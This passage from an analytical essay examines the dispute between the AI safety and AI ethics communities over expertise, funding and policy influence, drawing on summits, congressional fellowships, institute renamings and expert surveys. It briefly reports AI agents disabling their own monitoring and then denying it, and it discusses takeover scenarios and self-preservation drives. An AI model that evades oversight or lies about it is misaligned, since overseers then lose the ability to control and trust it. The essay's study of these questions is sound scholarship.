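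Cheung (2025) finds in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that the new language models of late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread fears of an existential threat, and that the British government responded in 2023 by changing its approach to AI. It called an international summit on AI safety for 1 and 2 November that year at Bletchley Park.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists trade union federations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among those who signed. The signatories called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted the government to deal with people losing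 their jobs because of an algorithm, or being refused fair loan terms because of their postcode.

The signatories based their claim to a seat partly on research and partly on experience. They asked for "a wide range of expertise" and for the voices of the communities most exposed to harm. A worker dismissed by an algorithm may know nothing about machine learning but still know better than the system's designers how it treats people and whether anyone hears an appeal. Such knowledge fits awkwardly into Abbott's theory, in which claims to jurisdiction usually rest on abstract knowledge. The signatories also claimed the word "safe", writing that making AI "truly safe" meant tackling the harms they had listed, and that doing so would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

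The government did not exclude all of its critics. Amba Kak, who ran AI Now, took part on both days as a representative of civil society. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she tells government leaders and company executives that they risk entrenching the dominance of a handful of private firms. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, also challenged the summit's theme while she was in Britain. Wang recounts that Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfake photographs. Whittaker had made the same argument about the word "existential" against Hinton six months earlier.

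The letter did not change the summit's subject, and Britain went on to set up its AI Safety Institute. But the critics may have somewhat influenced how the government described the institute, since its launch announcement listed bias and misinformation, as well as loss of control, among the risks it would explore.

Taking part has drawbacks for critics too. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey reflect on their own contributions to government consultations in Britain and Canada. They found openings for researchers to influence policy, but also saw the process produce hype and a sense that AI was inevitable. Critics who accept an invitation may be heard, but their presence may also make a narrow agenda look more balanced than it is.

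### Fellows in Washington

In Washington, the shortage of staff who understood technology gave outside experts a chance to gain influence. Congress heard from both the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Tech Policy Press's transcript of a House science committee hearing in June 2023 lists Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Rumman Chowdhury, then a responsible AI fellow at Harvard, among the witnesses. But testifying gives an expert far less time with a committee than working on its staff does.

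In October 2023 Politico reported that the charity Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to its article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the charity worked through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022 and committed nearly $3 million to. US law has allowed non-profits to pay for such fellows since 1970. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

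The fellows were part of a larger investment by Open Philanthropy, which had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and more than $15 million to RAND that year. The charity's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in the AI company Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who had written about machine ethics in 2012 and directed the charity's work on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board.

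Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies and draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, called the talk of cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He also thought Congress might take up AI only once, so time spent on one set of risks would not be available for the other. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows work on subjects their funders had a stake in.

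The funders rejected the charge. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the charity had not played an active role in choosing or placing the fellows and also funded people who did not share its concern about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policies, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both pointed out that other organisations fund fellows in Congress. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to philanthropy.

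The evidence on whether the fellowship screened candidates for their views is mixed. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the charity's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Some of the placements also mattered less for AI than the headline suggests. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate commerce committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science.

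The dispute over licences for developers is better evidence about interests, because it had identifiable winners and losers. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Raji expected licences to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors who couldn't afford to comply. Levine replied that the rules would burden those two companies most, since smaller companies building less dangerous systems would be exempt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition doesn't fit well with the idea of one coordinated network.

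Politico showed that the network had placed fellows in offices where people draft legislation, but it did not show that any fellow had changed the text of a bill. The licensing plan the network wanted did not become law. In October 2026, an AFP report in New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), described American AI policy under President Trump as relying mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders.

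Ethics researchers and civil rights groups had some access too. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and others briefed Congress on the harm existing AI systems do to civil rights, and Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance was far less organised and had much less money than its rivals. If so, the difference in access had at least as much to do with money as with the quality of either side's evidence.

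### Measurement scientists and the AI Safety Institute

In November 2023 the US government set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's scientists specialise in measurement and standards, so they had a claim to expertise that did not depend on either AI safety or AI ethics.

The next month, members of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST to question the state of AI safety research. They complained that its findings were often self-referential and had not received enough criticism from outside specialists. According to a Wired article reposted on AIPressRoom, they also pointed to "significant disagreement" among experts about how to define and measure safety, and thought the state of the field made it harder for NIST to lead. They also objected that NIST had not announced a competition for planned research grants,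 one of which might have gone to RAND.

The legislators asked for something close to the regular outside scrutiny that Ahmed and her colleagues later found missing from AI safety. Their letter is a rare case of an official body judging the field's scientific quality directly. But the legislators did not ask NIST to replace safety researchers with ethics researchers. NIST said it would reply through the usual channels, and on 19 December it invited experts and companies to comment on how to evaluate AI models. Wired could not establish whether the letter had prompted the invitation.

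NAIAC, a federal advisory committee, wanted NIST's AI Safety Institute to cover the concerns of AI ethics as well. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) recommended that the United States lead in measuring AI's effects on people and society, especially on groups that had historically suffered discrimination.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had tried to separate alignment from arguments about chatbot politics. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed the hiring. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge" and did not report how many staff objected.

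As reported, the objections concerned Christiano's associations and the way he was being hired, not any mistake in his research. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, considered him "extremely qualified" to work on the risks that President Biden's executive order had assigned to NIST, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But Kaushik also sympathised with the staff, since NIST had always done careful, well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

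The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Christiano as head of AI safety on 16 April. Government Executive (2024) noted that he had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* also named Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, as senior adviser and Mark Latonero as head of international engagement. Elham Tabassi, from NIST, was already chief technology officer. Raimondo had therefore put an alignment researcher in charge of the technical subject, alongside people from other backgrounds. Their roles complicate the view that Christiano's appointment was a takeover by effective altruists.

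The institute's budget was also small. VentureBeat reported that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute, about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy had given to a single think tank.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also work with the defence ministry's laboratory and gain a new team working on criminal misuse. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

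Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected what its staff had "always focused on". The 2023 launch announcement, which mentioned bias, had promised broader work. Both statements could be accurate if the institute had never done much about bias. In that case, Kyle mainly dropped a promise rather than existing work. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, expressing alarm. The AI Now Institute (2025) warned that advanced models themselves pose national security risks because they are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

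The government continued some work on discrimination. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would address bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds "socio-technical solutions", and its work on AI assurance. This resembles Abbott's division of labour but lacks the equal standing, since Kyle used the phrase "the most serious risks" only for the institute's work.

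The institute kept more of what AI safety researchers study. Kyle told the committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. So when the British institute changed its name, it stopped working on bias but kept loss of control in its remit.

The American government dropped the vocabulary of both AI safety and AI ethics. In early March 2025, according to Biometric Update, NIST sent the institute's research partners a new agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The Trump administration was then trying to rid AI of what it called ideological bias.

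Some members of Congress had already wanted to rename the institute. Axios (2025) reported in February that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, planned to reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. In May, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China Committee (2025) asked the commerce department to give the institute a larger role in countering China's progress in AI.

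On 3 June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called CAISI "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". MeriTalk quotes Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". A NIST presentation (2025) said the centre would be the AI industry's main point of contact in government. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that it would evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, as well as foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

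The items on Lutnick's list all involve a foreign enemy or a criminal, which makes them a matter for security agencies. The word "demonstrable" doesn't explain the selection. AI-assisted biological weapons were still mostly a forecast, while police had already arrested people because facial recognition software matched the wrong face. Buolamwini and Gebru had years earlier measured bias in related software that guesses a person's gender. Lutnick was doing boundary-work too, by using a scientific-sounding word that excluded a well-documented problem.

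Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw the new name as a turn from public accountability and long-term risk to speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, welcomed it as a bipartisan continuation of the institute's core mission. Each is right about part of the work. The institute continued to test models for dangerous abilities in chemistry or hacking, which had concerned AI safety researchers, but the new list omitted the effects on society that the advisory committee had wanted measured.

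Later changes were harder to interpret. In June 2026 The National (2026) reported that NIST's AI Safety Consortium had become the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with innovation and adoption among its aims. But by November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name did not include "safety", but it did include "superintelligence", a word that machine learning researchers had avoided in 2016 in order to be taken seriously.

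The new name didn't bring much authority. The Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, an independent division of the commerce department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version added that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, 2026). Outside experts of any kind cannot check unpublished evaluations. In August the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but had not published it by the next month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

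AI ethics lost more than AI safety in both countries. Safety researchers lost the name but could continue the work that overlapped with security, which in Britain included work on loss of control. They had to share this work with specialists in weapons, crime and computer security, who already had jurisdiction over much of it. Ethics researchers had no such overlap, because the people a biased system harms are seldom victims of a foreign enemy.

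### Two international texts

International bodies have drawn the boundary in opposite ways. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, covers all kinds of AI systems and treats safety and security as one ethical principle among several. It recommends policies on areas including gender, the environment, culture, education, work and health. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covers only general-purpose AI and treats bias as one of many safety risks.

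The second edition of the report, published in February 2026, is narrower than the first. It concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems, including cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on employment, and no longer has a separate section on bias. It summarises evidence and leaves policy choices to governments, whereas UNESCO tells governments what they should do.

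The report draws its authority from the reputation of the scientists who wrote it, and UNESCO's recommendation from the agreement of the governments that adopted it. Neither is legally binding, and a government can cite whichever suits it. Kyle, for example, used the report to justify keeping the risk of losing control of AI in the British institute's work.

### Who may test a model?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company told AFP that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. The American debate had now reached the question of who could be an evaluator, which is a question of jurisdiction in Abbott's strict sense, the legal right to do a kind of work.

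Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the commerce department and periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they would not need a licence.

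Governments can register AI evaluators to keep track of who does the work, or license them and bar anyone without a licence from doing it. Without licensing, an AI company could choose a lenient evaluator. Licensing would reduce that danger, but somebody would have to decide what a competent evaluator knows. In an established profession such as medicine, examiners can draw on long experience of which skills matter. There is no agreed method yet for showing that a general-purpose model is safe, so a licensing board might write one community's habits into law. It might also have to exclude some of the people with the most practical knowledge, since many of them have worked for the companies they would inspect.

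Accreditation is a possible compromise, in which an independent body vouches for some evaluators but others may still legally practise. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by AI companies or contractors they select. Independent funding would address the pressure to please a client more directly than a licence would, because a licensed evaluator may still need the client to hire it again.

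The draft would also have settled part of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, though it mentioned neither. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model that evaded its developer's control. A hiring system that unfairly rejected a million women would not have met these conditions. An expert on discrimination could have registered as an evaluator, but their findings about discrimination could not have stopped a release.

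AI safety advocates, not ethicists, led the public attack on the bill. They called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, which Obernolte had introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The article appeared in Transformer, which has close ties to the AI safety community. Anthropic had long been seen as the most safety-minded of the leading developers, as Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Now on the defensive, the company said it would rewrite a part of the bill that overrode some state laws.

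In 2023, critics such as Raji and Venkatasubramanian treated safety researchers, their funders and the AI companies as one network with a common interest. The quarrel over the bill counts against that view, because people in AI safety attacked the company that was supposedly their closest ally. The quarrel also suggests that legislators may care more about the distinction between developers and their inspectors than the one between safety and ethics.

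Other proposals in Congress would rely on different experts. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two from a single day that October. A House Democrat wanted to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee published a plan for dealing with "catastrophic" risks. If the first became law, courts would hear evidence about harm that had already happened, the kind ethics researchers are best at supplying. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, looks forward to more attention to consumer protection under a Democratic majority in the Congress that meets in January 2027.

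Companies have kept more of the decision for themselves in international agreements. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable in a model. Each company sets its own threshold, and the commitments are voluntary.

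## Is the dispute about knowledge or about authority?

There are two main ways to explain why AI safety and AI ethics researchers keep questioning each other's expertise. On the epistemic reading, they disagree about evidence, method and what matters. On the jurisdictional reading, they are competing for authority, funding and influence over policy.

The best evidence for the epistemic reading comes from disagreements that the rivalry can't explain. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Hinton and Bengio think intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun considers the chance effectively zero. The three have much the same training and standing, so a contest between two research communities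 doesn't explain why they disagree. Working for a large technology company doesn't explain it either, since LeCun spent years at Meta and Hinton spent years at Google. Hinton also gave up his job at Google to speak freely, and Gebru and Mitchell lost theirs because of their opinions.

One reason to read the dispute as a contest over jurisdiction is that each side describes the danger in a way that suits its own expertise. People who can test a model for deception tend to say that governments should fear deceptive models, while those who can audit a hiring system tend to warn about unfair ones. The dispute has also intensified when there were positions to fill, such as seats at the Bletchley Park summit, fellowships in Congress or the top safety post at NIST's institute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the whole divide as a struggle over how to allocate "scarce resources", including attention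 and funding.

The dispute can be partly about knowledge and partly about authority, because anyone who thinks another group is working on the wrong problem has a good reason to want that group's budget. Comparing the two readings requires finding cases where their predictions differ.

| Evidence | If the dispute is mainly about knowledge and values | If it is mainly about authority |
|---|---|---|
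| How researchers describe their own field | Much the same to every rival | Differently, to suit the rival |
| New capabilities and incidents | People revise their views, even at a cost to their side | People keep the views that help their side |
| Attention, money and policy time | The two sides argue whether or not there is enough for both | The two sides argue over whatever is scarce |
| A truce that gave both sides secure funding | Most of the disagreement would remain | Most of it would fade |

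### Shifting self-descriptions

Tyndall called science empirical when his rivals were clergymen and theoretical when they were engineers. Yampolskiy has made a similar switch. In 2013 and 2014, when his rivals were moral philosophers, he presented AI safety as engineering. By 2021 he was answering AI researchers who doubted the danger, and he presented AI safety as a specialty that ordinary engineers don't know. In a passage that Field quotes, he replied that the doubters are usually experts in one branch of AI, such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts in AI safety, just as a software developer "is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

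In AI ethics, for example, Gebru and Torres appealed to conventional engineering practice when they attacked companies trying to build AGI. Gebru's institute, DAIR, makes a different appeal in the research philosophy it published in 2022. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who compared this document with two other manifestos, report that it rejects technocratic hierarchies in favour of community leadership, shared authorship and a fairer distribution of resources. It also holds that people may refuse a harmful system even if engineers can build it. Here DAIR opposes experts and markets that decide for everybody else, and bases its claim to authority on justice and experience.

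These cases are weaker than Tyndall's, whose two descriptions of science were hard to reconcile. Yampolskiy's two claims are compatible, since computer security is a kind of engineering that most programmers don't know well. Gebru's two appeals are also compatible, because an engineer who wants to specify what a system is for could reasonably ask the people it will affect. An institute's manifesto and a journal article also have different purposes. Both cases show a speaker or an organisation choosing the description that works best against a particular rival, but two hand-picked examples can't show how common this is in either field. Finding out would require collecting statements from many people on each side and comparing what they tell different audiences.

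### Who changed their mind?

By late 2026, AI agents had weakened their own monitoring, and AI systems had proved theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove. Anyone who had doubted that either was possible had reason to change their mind.

In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, Gebru still considered claims of existential risk overblown. She told Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In her view, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", but were instead marketing those systems as superintelligent and lobbying to regulate themselves. A month earlier, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard,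 2026), published in The Intercept, had repeated the charge that Crawford made in 2016. Lennard argued that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich.

Gebru may have refused because she interprets the incidents differently, though a jurisdictional reader could take her refusal as a sign that she is protecting her position. People who think companies release badly made products expect the companies' agents to misbehave, and so do people who think the agents are beginning to pursue aims of their own. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that explanation. Suppose an incident like OpenAI's had an 80 per cent chance of happening under the bad-product explanation and a 90 per cent chance under the other. The incident would then multiply the odds of the second explanation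 by 9/8, so a person who was 1 per cent confident in it should become about 1.1 per cent confident.

The advances in mathematics are a bigger problem for her argument. "Faulty" and "unreliable" fairly describe an agent that disables its monitoring and then denies it, but they leave out most of what the same generation of models can do. She is partly right about lobbying. Anthropic's draft bill was weak enough to anger AI safety advocates, but it provided for independent evaluators, which is more than self-regulation.

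One critic's consistency is little evidence of anybody else's. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, changed his mind. In 2016 he asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk from AI, mainly because of malicious users. But Schmidt belongs to neither research community, and he changed his mind before the most striking evidence arrived.

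In October 2026, METR made a different kind of concession when it gave its best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low that July, even though evaluators' services matter more if models are dangerous. METR seems to have followed the evidence. Someone who sees the dispute as a contest over jurisdiction could reply that METR also found fault with Anthropic's methods, which keeps evaluators in demand. But if both alarm and reassurance count as signs of self-interest, no behaviour could count against that theory.

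To test whether warnings could change experts' minds, Field asked people who worked in machine learning to rate nine statements about AI risk, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and rate the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: an extract on alignment by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers of all four texts became very slightly more worried, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Field interprets this as evidence of stable worldviews, but only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. People may also be reluctant to contradict an answer they gave ten minutes earlier.

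Surveying the same people again now would be more informative, because it would show how far evidence such as the 2026 results in mathematics changes the views of experts who mostly have no part in the dispute. When Field published the survey in February 2025, 42 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 per cent thought that existing methods could produce it. Field had defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

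### Is attention scarce?

The charge of distraction, as Crawford and Lennard make it, assumes that people who worry about extinction will worry less about present harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The participants were 10,800 members of the public, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

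Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing immediate harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from these harms, those who read the existential headlines should have given lower ratings. The table shows how those headlines affected the ratings. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested many hypotheses at once.

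| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First (3,000 people) | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third (4,800 people) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second (3,000 people) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
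| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 significance threshold. This effect did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the only effect that clearly passed the threshold, readers became more concerned about immediate harms. Participants had taken in what they read, since the same headlines raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point out of five. Even so, they still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

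Hoes and Gilardi's published test of the distraction charge is good evidence that a few headlines don't push present harms out of people's minds. But it doesn't measure the effect of years of news coverage, and it measures concern rather than how people divide limited resources. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but hearing time or grant money given to one can't also go to the other. Rankings would be closer to a real choice, because one item can rise only if another falls. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in their earlier experiments, but the published test relies on the ratings.

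Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs in politics and business that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They broke the charge into four supposed effects: such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk was the cause, and whether it would take effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on problems such as deepfakes. They also cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics and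 funding for it had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased.

They conclude that the charge lacks empirical support, though they allow for some trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Their own evidence is also incomplete. Funding for AI ethics may have grown less than it otherwise would have, and nobody can observe that alternative. Newsom's decisions show one governor's preferences, not how much time the legislature spent on each subject.

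Anyone who argues that talk of extinction distracts from bias because attention is scarce also has to consider whether AI ethics distracts from climate change. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, point out that academics, governments and the media have limited resources, and they think AI has already taken attention from poverty, climate change and international conflict.

The bitterest exchanges have often been over resources that are clearly scarce in the short run, such as places at a summit or the remit of a government institute. The jurisdictional reading predicts this, but the pattern is only weak evidence for it, because sincere people also argue hardest when a decision is near and being ignored does the most damage.

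### Disagreements that would survive a truce

The AI safety and AI ethics communities would still have at least three things to argue about even if both had secure funding for twenty years and every government appointed equal numbers of advisers from each.

Part of the dispute is about the burden of proof. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called for "serious discussion about actual risks" in place of "fearmongering narratives" about existential ones. *Big bang, low bar* examines that editorial, and its title suggests the opposite principle, that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people need before they take it seriously. On this principle, if a loss L has probability p, a precaution that costs C and would prevent the loss is worth taking whenever p × L is greater than C. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss is therefore worth taking if the probability is above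 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this rule for governments that can't justify p to the people they restrict. Two people who agreed on p could therefore still disagree about what to do, even if neither stood to gain from the answer.

They might also disagree about how much future people matter. This makes little difference if the probability of extinction is a few per cent, but a large one if it is tiny. If the probability is one in a million, the expected loss among the eight billion people alive today is 8,000 lives, which would put extinction behind many ordinary causes of death. If a trillion future people count equally too, the expected loss is about a million lives.

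Some critics of this way of weighing lives don't side with AI ethics either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also says that a focus on immediate harms fails to describe what AI may do to poorer countries, and that nobody should dismiss existential risks altogether.

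The remaining disagreement is about how a catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since no single emission does much harm.

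Kasirzadeh describes the accumulative route in four steps. Something goes wrong in one place, the effects spread through connected systems, each failure makes others worse, and eventually society passes a threshold and changes abruptly. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals use insecure household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

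This is a thought experiment and gives no probability, so a sceptic can call it as speculative as a robot takeover. It also needs to explain why damage would build up faster than people could repair it, given that societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and financial crashes. But if the accumulative hypothesis is right, research on surveillance, disinformation and unfair treatment is also research on existential risk, and the two communities have been arguing about different parts of one process. Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons why they grew apart. The first is that discussion of takeovers developed around models of an agent pursuing a reward, which describe only some AI systems. The second is that several prominent participants in that discussion held philosophies, such as longtermism, that many ethics researchers found objectionable or irrelevant. Both reasons concern methods and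 values, as the epistemic reading predicts.

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other arguments about how a catastrophe would happen. In one, the argument from human frailty, AI can endanger humanity only through human carelessness, malice or poor judgement. Since there are already good reasons to reduce these failings, nobody needs to devote many resources to takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that the claim becomes true but useless if a defender calls every possible cause a human failing.

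The other argument is that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. People could refuse to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances would help little, because a superintelligence could hack, bribe and persuade its way past them. This assumes much of what is in dispute, that greater intelligence would bring control over power stations and armies. They are more convincing about the chance to refuse to build the machine. Developers would have to recognise the danger in time and then agree to stop, and when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

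Experts who mostly belong to neither camp disagree about the same questions. The 111 people in Field's survey were mainly academics in machine learning, and AI ethics was not among the occupations they could choose. Their answers tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. One respondent took a position close to Kasirzadeh's, saying the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms that accumulate.

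Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have held both opinions.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from ignorance. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to preserve itself and acquire resources. It is central to AI safety, but 63 per cent of survey respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The survey's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are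 already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

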